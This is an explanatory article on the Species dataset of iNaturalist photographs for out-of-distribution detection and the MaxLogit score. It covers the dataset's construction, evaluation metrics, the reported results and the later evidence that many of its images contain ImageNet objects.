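# The Species Dataset for Out-of-Distribution Detection and the MaxLogit Baseline

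## What the dataset contains and how it was built

Species is a set of 714,379 photographs of 1,316 species of animals, plants, fungi and microscopic organisms. Researchers use it to test whether an image classifier can recognise when a picture shows something outside the classes it learned. The photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post and identify pictures of wild organisms. The dataset's makers chose species that have no class in ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled images. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2022) presented Species at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), together with a simple new detection method called MaxLogit and a benchmark of driving scenes.

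### Detecting what a classifier has no class for

An image classifier assigns every picture it receives to one of a fixed list of classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input belongs to none of the classes a model learned to recognise. For example, ImageNet-1K, a standard training set with 1,000 classes, has a class for sea lions but none for fur seals, so a classifier with only these classes cannot label a Galápagos fur seal correctly. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found in *In or Out?* (2023), a study of OOD test sets, that such a classifier often returns "sea lion". A system that flags the fur seal as unfamiliar can pass the picture to a person or fall back on a cautious default.

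Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the class list. ImageNet-21K does have a fur seal class, and in Bitterwolf and colleagues' test, a classifier with that longer list labelled 92% of the fur seal photographs correctly and called only 6% of them sea lions. Image quality is not part of the usual definition. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detection methods, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution for any classifier that has a dog class. Bitterwolf and colleagues also require that out-of-distribution test images contain no object from an in-distribution class, even in the background.

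A detector needs a number to decide by. For each image it computes an anomaly score, higher when the image looks more unfamiliar, and flags the image when the score reaches a chosen threshold. The simplest scores come straight from the classifier's output. For an image, the network produces one raw number per class, called a logit: z₁, z₂, … zₙ for n classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

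pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%. Logits of 1, −2 and −3 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The older baseline score is the negative of the maximum softmax probability (MSP), here −0.94. It is based on the observation that classifiers tend to be more confident about images from their own classes than about images from other classes. MaxLogit skips softmax and uses the negative of the largest logit.

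Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of anomalies the detector catches against the share of ordinary images it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a random anomalous image scores higher than a random ordinary one. A score no better than chance gets 50%, and a value below 50% means the score tends to rank anomalies as more familiar than ordinary images.

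The other common measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the single threshold that gives 95% recall. Its meaning depends on which group counts as positive, and papers differ on this. Hendrycks and colleagues count anomalies as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ordinary images that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies. In an early version of the paper, they justified this choice on the grounds that each false alarm may need a person's attention. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, the first release of the benchmark just mentioned, count in-distribution images as positives, and so do Bitterwolf and colleagues. For both groups, FPR95 is the share of anomalies that a detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the ordinary images.

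FPR95 can differ greatly depending on whether anomalies or ordinary images are treated as positives. Suppose that out of 100 anomalies, 90 score higher than every ordinary image and 10 score lower than every ordinary image. The AUROC is 90% under either convention. With anomalies as positives, FPR95 is 100%, because catching 95 anomalies means lowering the threshold past all the ordinary images. With ordinary images as positives, FPR95 is 10%, because accepting 95% of the ordinary images lets through only the 10 low-scoring anomalies. A benchmark's convention can't be inferred from its date. Zhang and colleagues went back to treating anomalies as positives, so FPR95 means different things in two releases of OpenOOD. AUROC doesn't depend on the convention, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which Hendrycks and colleagues also report, does. AUPR also changes with the proportion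 of anomalies in the test.

### ImageNet-21K and the overlap with CIFAR

ImageNet's makers took its classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They searched the web for pictures using each class's keywords and had people check that the pictures matched. ImageNet-21K is the large version, with roughly 22,000 classes, and ImageNet-1K is a subset of it. In 2021, Ridnik and colleagues prepared ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K with separate training and validation images. Developers often pretrain a network on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a specific task.

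By 2021 researchers were testing such pretrained networks for OOD detection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two older sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. They fine-tuned a network on one set and then measured how well it recognised images from the other as foreign. Fort and colleagues and, separately, Koner and colleagues reported very good results that year for Vision Transformers, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that over 1,000 classes of ImageNet-21K overlap with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has a single class for birds, but a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K has already learned from labelled pictures of many kinds of bird, so birds are not new to it when the test treats them as foreign. In the slides for their ICML talk, Hendrycks and colleagues called the practice "invalid". They did not publish a list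 of the overlapping classes or explain how they counted them.

The weight of this objection depends on the purpose of the test. A fine-tuned classifier has a definite class list, so it is reasonable to test whether it rejects images from outside that list, as the CIFAR experiments do. Those experiments cannot show how a network responds to a kind of object for which it never had a labelled example, which is closer to what a deployed system would face. It is also uncertain whether the overlap inflated the results by much. Bitterwolf and colleagues later compared classifiers with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining to see whether pretraining gave a particular advantage on foreign classes that ImageNet-21K contains, and found no substantial difference. Their in-distribution set was ImageNet-1K, though, so the result may not carry over to CIFAR. Species was made to avoid this uncertainty by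 providing a test set with no overlap.

Many citations date the paper to 2019 because the preprint first appeared in November of that year, but Species was added in February 2022, to check earlier claims about Vision Transformers. In an early version, Hendrycks and colleagues concentrated on finding anomalous objects in street scenes. They tested whole-image classifiers on existing material such as random noise, textures and pictures of places. The May 2022 version went to ICML and appears in the proceedings as *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, on pages 8759 to 8773. By then, Andy Zou and Joe Kwon had joined the original six authors.

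### From iNaturalist to the finished set

Hendrycks and colleagues chose species that were not among the classes of ImageNet-21K, then scraped photographs of them from iNaturalist. Since ImageNet-1K is a subset of ImageNet-21K, the species should be missing from ImageNet-1K too.

iNaturalist suits the purpose because its photographs are labeled with a species name, which general image collections rarely provide. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who used many of its images in their own test set, considered the names very reliable and generally did not recheck them. They also found that iNaturalist has many pictures of animal tracks and remains, which carry the right species name but do not show the organism.

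Hendrycks and colleagues cleaned the photographs in two steps. They first discarded every image that scored below a cutoff on a blind image quality assessment, in which software rates a picture without comparing it to an undistorted original. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to flag low-quality or irrelevant images for removal. They don't describe checking the photographs for objects from ImageNet classes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues later found such objects in many of the images.

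Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the species into ten groups. The last column of the table shows the average number of images per species.

| Group | Species | Images | Images per species |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amphibians | 79 | 31,411 | 398 |
| Arachnids | 48 | 11,575 | 241 |
| Fish | 208 | 111,377 | 535 |
| Fungi | 202 | 163,049 | 807 |
| Insects | 189 | 116,635 | 617 |
| Mammals | 96 | 24,244 | 253 |
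| Microorganisms | 61 | 1,462 | 24 |
| Mollusks | 211 | 119,465 | 566 |
| Plants | 176 | 120,089 | 682 |
| Protozoa | 46 | 15,072 | 328 |
| Total | 1,316 | 714,379 | 543 |

The groups differ greatly in size. Fungi account for 163,049 images, almost 23% of the dataset, and microorganisms for 1,462, or 0.2%. Fungi, plants, mollusks, insects and fish together make up 88%. A test on all the images pooled together, or on a random sample of them, therefore mostly measures how a detector handles those five groups. Hendrycks and colleagues computed a separate AUROC for each group and averaged the ten values with equal weight. This keeps fungi from dominating the result, but it gives each microorganism image about 110 times the influence of each fungus image. Neither method is wrong, but they can give different results for the same detector.

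The grouping is practical rather than taxonomic. Protozoa have their own group, although they are single-celled and would ordinarily count as microorganisms. There is no group for birds or reptiles. The paper does not comment on either point.

Species is easy to confuse with another test set from the same website, which Yang and colleagues list next to it as "iNaturalist". Huang and Li selected that set's 10,000 images from 110 plant species in 2021, for use with ImageNet-1K. A result "on iNaturalist" in a paper on OOD detection usually refers to this plant set.

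### Two versions for two kinds of test

Hendrycks and colleagues released the images in two arrangements. One tests pretrained ImageNet classifiers without further training. The user computes anomaly scores for ImageNet images and Species images, treats all the Species images as out-of-distribution, and measures how well the scores separate the two sets.

The other arrangement divides the images by individual species and simulates a task from ecology. The user fine-tunes a classifier to tell some of the species apart. At test time it receives new pictures of those species mixed with pictures of species it has not learned, and has to pick out the unlearned ones. This is probably the harder problem, since a known fungus and an unknown one can look much more alike than a fungus and a typical ImageNet object. It also resembles a plausible use, such as a survey camera that photographs an organism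 missing from its list. However, the paper contains no experiment of this kind, and the authors do not specify which species should count as known. Research groups that choose different species will not be able to compare their results.

In the ICML text, Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that the underlying problem will remain whatever training set is used. They say, without giving a source, that iNaturalist has no images for over half of known species, so a model pretrained on the whole site would still meet organisms it had never seen. This supports the need for OOD detection in biology, but Species would not be a valid OOD test for such a model, because all of its photographs come from iNaturalist and would have been in the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues aimed to keep Species separate only from ImageNet-21K and its subsets, so it may overlap with other large collections used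 for training.

### What the authors left undocumented

The most important omission is how Hendrycks and colleagues established that Species shares no classes with ImageNet-21K, as they state. They could have compared scientific names, compared common names, traced each species through WordNet or judged each case by hand, and these methods give different answers. Bitterwolf and colleagues discuss an ImageNet-1K class named both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*. The Latin name covers only the Bornean orangutan, so the Sumatran orangutan is in ImageNet by the common name but not by the Latin one. Bitterwolf and colleagues rule out any animal that fits even one of a class's names. The check is harder for ImageNet-21K because it mixes narrow and broad classes, so a species without its own class may still belong to a broader one.

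The paper also does not explain how the 1,316 species were chosen from the many more that must have been absent from ImageNet-21K. It does not name the quality software or give its cutoff, and it does not report how many images each cleaning step removed, how many workers looked at each picture, or what instructions they received. It also gives no estimate of the errors that remain.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave more detail about other data in the same paper than about Species. For an experiment with classifiers that assign several labels to one image, they chose 20 out-of-distribution classes by hand and printed their WordNet identifiers, so readers can check the choice. They also inspected examples from their dataset of real driving scenes and estimated that label errors affect 3.9% of the validation images. A similar estimate for Species would have required someone to check a few hundred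 photographs for ImageNet objects.

The legal status of the photographs is also unclear. According to Ecosyste.ms' *The Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS) Benchmark*, an entry in an index of open-source software, the authors' code repository carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse and modify the contents. That licence does not by itself settle the rights to pictures other people took. In *Scaling OOD Detection*, the repository's introductory file, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues give no separate licence for the Species images and do not credit the photographers. They do explain that they cannot redistribute the images of the driving scenes.

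The same file has a download link for Species, which was still there in November 2024. The dataset has never had a numbered release, so researchers have no version to cite. As of April 2025, the last change Ecosyste.ms had recorded to the repository was from February 2023.

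## The authors' experiments with the maximum logit score

Hendrycks and colleagues used Species to compare MSP and MaxLogit on classifiers with thousands of classes. MSP is the negative of the top softmax probability, and MaxLogit is the negative of the largest logit, z_max.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) as a way to find images that a classifier has mislabelled and images from outside its classes. They cautioned that the top probability is misleading on its own, because classifiers are often confident about both kinds of image. It is still useful for ranking images, since correctly classified ones tend to get even higher probabilities.

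### Why similar classes mislead MSP

Hendrycks and colleagues motivate MaxLogit with a problem that MSP has on datasets with many similar classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes that look quite different from each other, while ImageNet-1K has many that look alike, such as its dog breeds. A classifier can have strong evidence that a picture shows a dog but little evidence about the breed. Softmax then splits the probability among several breeds, so the top probability is low and MSP classifies the picture as unfamiliar, although the only difficulty is choosing between classes the network was trained on.

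A made-up example with 1,000 classes shows the effect. A familiar image fits two similar classes equally well, while an unfamiliar image resembles only one class, and less strongly.

| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logits | 10, 10 and 998 zeros | 8 and 999 zeros |
| Top probability | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Logarithm of the top probability | −0.72 | −0.29 |
| Largest logit | 10 | 8 |
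| Logarithm of the sum of exp(zₖ) | 10.72 | 8.29 |

The MSP scores are −0.49 and −0.75, so MSP wrongly ranks the familiar image as the more anomalous. The MaxLogit scores are −10 and −8, which is the right order.

MSP fails in this example because two classes are similar, not because there are many classes. With 10,000 classes and the same non-zero logits, the top probabilities would be 0.41 and 0.23, and MSP would rank the images correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that MaxLogit suits large problems because the number of classes does not affect unnormalised logits. That is true of the formula, but a network trained on more classes may learn different logits.

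However, MaxLogit doesn't measure the classifier's doubt between familiar classes. The familiar image's top probability of 0.49 is a fair estimate of the chance that the classifier has picked the right one of the two classes, and MaxLogit loses that information. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) compares scores for detecting a classifier's own mistakes on familiar classes. For VGG16, an older ImageNet network, the AUROC fell from 86.6% with MSP to 78.8% with MaxLogit. MSP was originally proposed for detecting both misclassified and out-of-distribution images, and MaxLogit is a candidate to replace it only for the out-of-distribution images.

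### The link with the energy score

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the top class gives the exact relation between the two scores:

log(top probability) = z_max − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Moving the last term to the other side gives:

z_max = log(top probability) + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The last term is the log-sum-exp of the logits, which measures their overall size. The largest logit therefore combines the classifier's confidence in its answer with this overall size. In the example, the familiar image scores 0.43 lower on the first term and 2.43 higher on the last, so its largest logit is higher by 2.

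The log-sum-exp can also serve as a score by itself. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed its negative, which they call the energy, about a year after MaxLogit first appeared. The logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar images tend to have lower energy and a higher largest logit, so much of the useful difference cancels when the two are added. In their example, a CIFAR-10 picture and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but log-sum-exp values of 11.19 and 7.11.

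Energy and MaxLogit are similar because the log-sum-exp exceeds the largest logit by at most log n, and by little when one logit dominates. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) attributes the similarity to negative energy being a smooth approximation of the largest logit. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, describe all three scores in one scheme: MaxLogit uses only the top logit, energy adds a contribution from the others, and MSP subtracts a contribution from them. Each score came first on one of three ImageNet-1K networks. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test energy, so their results support MaxLogit over MSP but do not show that it is the best simple use of the logits.

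MaxLogit and energy share a theoretical weakness. Adding the same number to every logit of an image raises the largest logit but does not change the softmax outputs. Cattelan and Silva note that the usual training loss depends only on those outputs, so training does not fix the overall level of the logits. A shift in this level can change the ranking of images only if it differs between them. If the network added 3 to every logit of the unfamiliar image above, its largest logit would be 11 and MaxLogit would rank it as the more familiar of the two, even though every predicted probability would stay the same. Cattelan and Silva found that most of the ImageNet classifiers they examined have logits that average close to zero across the test images. That makes a large general offset uncommon, but the level could still vary from one image to the next, so experiments are needed to determine whether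 MaxLogit works.

### Results on Species

For the Species experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues tested three networks that Ridnik and colleagues had trained on ImageNet-21K-P. TResNet-M is a convolutional network, the traditional design for images, which passes small filters over the picture. ViT-B-16 is a Vision Transformer, which divides the picture into patches. Mixer-B-16 also uses patches but combines them with simple fully connected layers. The ImageNet-21K-P validation images served as the ordinary examples, and each Species group served as a separate set of anomalies. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

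| Group | MSP, TResNet-M | MSP, ViT-B-16 | MSP, Mixer-B-16 | MaxLogit, TResNet-M | MaxLogit, ViT-B-16 | MaxLogit, Mixer-B-16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amphibians | 40.1 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 48.3 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| Arachnids | 45.6 | 44.8 | 47.1 | 54.6 | 55.0 | 57.2 |
| Fish | 40.6 | 41.2 | 41.8 | 55.5 | 53.6 | 53.4 |
| Fungi | 66.0 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 76.8 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Insects | 46.8 | 47.6 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 52.8 | 52.1 |
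| Mammals | 45.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 47.5 | 46.3 |
| Microorganisms | 76.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 82.4 | 81.0 | 84.9 |
| Mollusks | 44.5 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 51.9 | 49.8 | 51.6 |
| Plants | 68.4 | 65.7 | 67.2 | 75.8 | 72.9 | 73.9 |
| Protozoa | 72.9 | 71.8 | 71.2 | 81.6 | 81.8 | 79.1 |
| Mean | 54.6 | 53.7 | 54.7 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 62.5 |

MaxLogit raises the mean by about 8 points for each network. It beats MSP in 28 of the 30 comparisons in the paper's table, although Hendrycks and colleagues write that it does so on every test set and for all three networks. Both exceptions are on mammals. For ViT-B-16 the difference is a negligible 0.1 points, and for Mixer-B-16 MaxLogit is 1.8 points worse.

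The means, 62% or 63% for MaxLogit, hide a sharp division between the groups. For every network, MSP falls below 50% on amphibians, arachnids, fish, insects, mammals and mollusks, so the networks tended to assign higher confidence to animals they had not been trained to recognize than to ordinary validation images. MaxLogit mostly corrects this reversal, but its average over these six groups is only 51% to 53%, depending on the network, which is barely better than chance. On fungi, microorganisms, plants and protozoa it averages 78% to 79%.

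Hendrycks and colleagues do not discuss why MSP does worse than chance on the animals. Their argument about similar classes could explain this if having similar classes lowers confidence more on ordinary ImageNet images than on the Species photographs. Picture quality could also contribute, because the Species photographs passed a quality filter and may be clearer than typical ImageNet pictures. Fungi and microorganisms probably look less like the objects in ImageNet than fish or frogs from species the model was not trained on, which would make them easier to detect with either score.

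Weighting the ten groups equally matters little here. If the published figures cover all the images in each group, the AUROC for the whole dataset is the average of the group values, weighted by number of images. For TResNet-M this gives 53.7% with MSP and 63.2% with MaxLogit, almost the same as the published means. The 1,462 microorganism images raise the equal-weight average, but the large fungi and plant groups have a similar effect on the weighted one.

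### The disagreement about Vision Transformers

The comparison between networks was a reply to *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), in which Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan reported that large pretrained transformers do very well even in hard cases, where the new classes resemble the training classes. In their main test, they measured how well Vision Transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 distinguished CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. The best earlier AUROC was about 85%. Their strongest network reached 92% with MSP and 96% with the Mahalanobis distance. They also scored about 96% themselves when they sorted the images by eye as a rough human benchmark.

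The Mahalanobis distance is a feature-based score, meaning that it uses the network's internal representation of an image just before the logits. The user first computes the average representation of each class from the training images, and a covariance matrix that describes how representations vary within classes. The anomaly score of a new image is its distance to the nearest class average, with less weight given to directions in which representations vary more within classes.

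The type of network clearly affected the results. Two convolutional networks with the same kind of pretraining reached AUROCs of 81% and 84% with MSP, and 82% and 90% with the Mahalanobis distance. Fort and colleagues also showed that the AUROC rose to 99.5% with ten labelled images of each foreign class.

Hendrycks and colleagues read the work of Fort and colleagues as suggesting that Vision Transformers "can make out-of-distribution detection trivial". Fort and colleagues were more careful, claiming large improvements on several difficult tasks and near-ideal performance on the CIFAR pair. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that ImageNet-21K already contains the CIFAR-10 classes. They also pointed to the Species results, where ViT-B-16 has a slightly lower mean than the convolutional TResNet-M with both scores. In their talk, they summed this up by calling Vision Transformers "not especially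 effective".

This is good evidence against a general advantage for Vision Transformers. Fort and colleagues also tested a ViT-B-16 with MSP, and it reached 92% on the CIFAR pair, so its 53.7% on Species is not due to a different design or score. But the experiment does not identify the cause of the drop, because the two tests differed in more than the overlap between classes. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned their network on 100 classes and tested it on small pictures of common objects, while the Species test used a network with thousands of classes and no fine-tuning.

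The reply also leaves out the method that worked best for Fort and colleagues. On Species, Hendrycks and colleagues tested only MSP and MaxLogit, both of which come from the logits, so a Vision Transformer's internal representation might still separate the unfamiliar species. They tried the Mahalanobis distance with 1,000 classes but ran into numerical errors because the covariance matrix was nearly singular, so how well a stable version would perform remains unknown. They also conclude that "simply scaling up" Vision Transformers does not make detection trivial, but they tested only one Vision Transformer and so did not measure the effect of scale.

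One experiment by Fort and colleagues bears on the overlap objection. They fine-tuned a Vision Transformer that had been pretrained on images without labels, so it had never learned a class for birds or trucks before it saw CIFAR-100. With the Mahalanobis distance it reached 88.8%, still above the earlier best. A network pretrained with labels, and stopped early to give it about the same classification accuracy, reached 93.1%. In this comparison, labels for the overlapping classes can therefore explain at most about 4 points of the gain. The gap was wider with MSP, where the network pretrained without labels reached 81.3% and the one pretrained with labels reached 88.8%. Both networks had seen pictures of the same kinds of object during pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show how much seeing those objects contributed.

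### Results on other datasets

Hendrycks and colleagues tested MaxLogit on seven other in-distribution datasets or benchmarks. It had the higher average AUROC on each, though the gain varied widely.

| Dataset | What the detector judges | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ImageNet-1K | Whole images | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| Places365 | Whole images | 76.0 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Whole images | 90.08 | 90.22 |
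| PASCAL VOC | Images with several labels | 74.2 | 90.9 |
| COCO | Images with several labels | 70.7 | 90.3 |
| StreetHazards | Single pixels | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| BDD-Anomaly | Single pixels | 87.7 | 92.6 |

Hendrycks and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, for ImageNet-1K and Places365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and forests. The anomalies were random noise, computer-generated blobs, textures and pictures of scenes. The ImageNet-1K averages are not fully consistent. For MSP, the main text gives 84.6% and the appendix gives 85.2%, but the six individual results in the appendix average about 83.8%. MaxLogit improves on MSP by between 2 and 3.5 points, depending on which average is used. It scores slightly lower than MSP on one set, the blobs, with 79% against 80%.

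On Places365, much of MaxLogit's gain comes from the blobs, where it raises the AUROC from 72% to 98%. The most realistic test uses photographs of 69 kinds of scene the classifier did not learn, and on these MaxLogit only improves the AUROC from 61% to 64%. An average that includes artificial patterns can overstate the benefit for ordinary photographs.

The tiny difference on CIFAR-10 fits the argument about similar classes, since its ten classes are easy to tell apart. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that earlier work on small datasets had missed how useful the largest logit is. The choice of measure may also have hidden some of the benefit. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, but the share of anomalies that the detector accepted, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, fell from 51% to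 33%.

To test their explanation another way, Hendrycks and colleagues devised a second score, KL matching. For each class, they average the softmax outputs of the validation images that the classifier assigns to it, which gives a template of how probability usually spreads for that class. A new image's anomaly score is how much its softmax output differs from the closest template, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. KL matching's AUROC was 88.7% on ImageNet-1K and 85.8% on Places365, about as good as MaxLogit's. KL matching uses only the softmax probabilities, so they contain enough information to detect the anomalies, and MSP loses it by using only the top probability. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred MaxLogit because it needs no validation images, and they did not try KL matching on Species.

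The gains on PASCAL VOC and COCO are the largest, at 17 and 20 points, but MSP is a weak baseline there. Several labels can be correct for one photograph in these datasets, so the classifier uses the logistic function to compute a separate probability for each label. A picture of a person on a horse can score high for both. Softmax makes the probabilities sum to one, so two correct labels lower each other's scores, as with the two similar classes. The natural alternative, the largest of the separate probabilities, would rank images exactly as MaxLogit does, because the logistic function increases with the logit. The results therefore show that softmax is the wrong choice for such classifiers, but not that logits are better than the classifier's own probabilities. MaxLogit also clearly beat several general anomaly detectors, the best of which reached 68% on PASCAL VOC and 70% on COCO.

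In the two driving benchmarks, the detector scores every pixel, so it can mark an unfamiliar object in an ordinary street. StreetHazards consists of simulated scenes with objects inserted from 250 computer models. BDD-Anomaly consists of real photographs in which motorcycles, trains and bicycles count as anomalies, and Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image containing them from the training data. MaxLogit and MSP both raise false alarms along the outlines of familiar objects, where the classifier is unsure which side of the edge a pixel belongs to, but MaxLogit raises fewer. The authors suggest that one class's logit rises as the other's falls, so the largest logit can stay level across the edge while the top probability dips. Precision remained poor because anomalous pixels are rare. The AUPR on StreetHazards was 10.6% for MaxLogit and 6.6% for MSP, and on BDD-Anomaly it was 5.4% and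 3.7%.

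## How the dataset was used and what inspection of its images found

Hendrycks and colleagues built Species for classifiers trained on ImageNet-21K, but researchers soon also used it with the smaller ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf and colleagues name three early examples: a survey of anomaly detection by Salehi and colleagues, the first release of OpenOOD, and RankFeat, a detection method by Song, Sebe and Wang. Hendrycks also co-authored the survey and OpenOOD.

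### Species in OpenOOD and in a comparison of methods

For the ImageNet-1K benchmark in OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues built the near-OOD group from 10,000 Species images, Huang and Li's plant photographs, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. Near-OOD images differ from the training data in content but not obviously in style. The far-OOD group consisted of textures, handwritten digits and house numbers.

Yang and colleagues describe all four near-OOD sets as "carefully curated" to remove images that belong to ImageNet-1K classes. It is unclear from this wording whether they removed the images themselves or relied on the makers of each set. For CIFAR-10, they report leaving out 1,207 Tiny ImageNet images because of overlap, but they give no such count for Species and do not explain how they chose the 10,000 images.

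Another team, Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues, used far more of the dataset in *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). They treated the ten Species groups as separate test sets for an ImageNet-1K classifier, using at most 12,800 images per group and 1,408 for microorganisms. That makes at most about 115,000 images, or 16% of the dataset. Capping the images per group stops fungi from outnumbering the rest.

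They were testing their own method, C-PEPR, which trains a small extra network to predict the internal representation of an image from the classifier's output probabilities. The prediction tends to contain a few large values for familiar images and to stay closer to zero for unfamiliar ones. The final score adds a small contribution from the actual representation. The main competitor was Huang and Li's MOS, which sorts the classes into groups and trains the classifier to recognise when an image belongs to none of a group's classes.

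C-PEPR led on average across 14 test sets, but its lead depended on how much weight Species received. The first and third rows of the table give the published average AUROCs in percent, and the other two are calculated from the published results for each set.

| Test sets in the average | C-PEPR | MOS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four older sets (Places, SUN, Textures, iNaturalist plants) | 81.2 | 89.6 |
| Ten Species groups | 85.4 | 79.6 |
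| All 14 sets, equally weighted | 84.2 | 82.4 |
| Four older sets, with Species as a fifth | 82.0 | 87.6 |

If Species counted as one dataset, MOS would win by more than five points. Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues discuss this, noting that researchers have no agreed way of weighting OOD test sets. They kept the ten groups separate to follow Hendrycks and colleagues. This gave Species ten fourteenths of the weight in the final score, so the conclusion depended heavily on whether its images were out-of-distribution.

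### The inspection of 400 images

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected by eye 400 random images from each of eleven out-of-distribution test sets used with ImageNet-1K, looking for objects from any of its 1,000 classes. They found such objects in 228 of the 400 Species images (57.0%). The table compares this rate with those of some of the other sets.

| Test set | Where the images come from | Images with an ImageNet-1K object |
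|---|---|---:|
| Places | Scenes from Places365 | 59.5% |
| Species | iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| Textures | Photographs of surface patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | iNaturalist | 2.5% |

With a sample of 400, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the true share for Species probably lies between 52% and 62%. The inspectors were lenient, since they left unclear images out of the count. The plant set, whose species Huang and Li picked by hand, also comes from iNaturalist but has hardly any contamination, so the website itself is not the cause.

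Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, an image's label falls under an in-distribution class. The clearest case in Species is its largest group, the fungi, which mostly coincides with the ImageNet-1K class "mushroom". In incidental contamination, the label is outside the in-distribution classes, but the image also shows an object from one of them. One of their examples is a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background, which are also an ImageNet-1K class.

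Bitterwolf and colleagues give one figure, 57%, for both kinds together, but fungi cannot account for most of it. Fungi make up 23% of Species, so even if every fungus photograph showed a mushroom, about 34 of the 57 percentage points would have to come from other images. Bitterwolf and colleagues say that many of the other species also belong to ImageNet-1K classes.

Checking a species name against a list of classes prevents neither kind. A fungus whose name is not on the list can still belong to a listed class such as "mushroom". Tracing each species up the WordNet hierarchy would catch only some of these cases. For example, the class "police dog" is neither above nor below any breed of dog in WordNet, but its pictures mostly show German shepherds.

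Class labels cannot reveal ImageNet objects in the background of an image, such as an orange. Software could search for these objects, but it would need to recognise ImageNet classes reliably in difficult pictures, which is close to the ability the test is meant to measure. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore conclude that people must check the images for a test set to be both clean and challenging.

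### How contamination distorts the results

The error affects good detectors more than poor ones. In the flying fox picture, a Vision Transformer identified the oranges with high confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a failure to flag an out-of-distribution image. The weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect of this contamination by scoring the 400 Species images before and after removing the contaminated ones. The table shows results for a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Each figure is an FPR95, the share of Species images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary images. The last column is calculated from the other two.

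| Score | All 400 images | 172 clean images | 228 contaminated images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 66.2% | 40.7% | 86% |
| MaxLogit | 65.5% | 35.5% | 88% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 49.5% | 16.3% | 75% |

Removing the contaminated images lowered the false positive rate by 25.6 points for MSP and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. For the Mahalanobis distance, about 86% of the apparent errors on the full sample were images that contained an ImageNet-1K object. MaxLogit's advantage over MSP was less than one point on the full sample and about five points on the clean one. That gap is only nine images, so it is weak evidence about the two scores, but it shows how contamination can hide a difference between them.

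Contamination also shrinks the differences between networks. EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network trained only on ImageNet-1K, accepted 80.2% of the full sample and 69.8% of the clean images with MSP. The Vision Transformer's lead over it was 14 points before cleaning and 29 after. Both networks accepted well over 80% of the contaminated images, which added a similar number of false errors to each result.

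A simple calculation shows how far contamination limits the possible scores. Suppose a perfect detector ranks every clean foreign image above every ordinary image, and contaminated images score just like ordinary ones. A clean image then wins every comparison with an ordinary image, and a contaminated one wins half:

AUROC = 0.43 × 1 + 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.715

A perfect detector would reach only 71.5%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, it would also accept 95% of the contaminated ones, giving a false positive rate of 54%.

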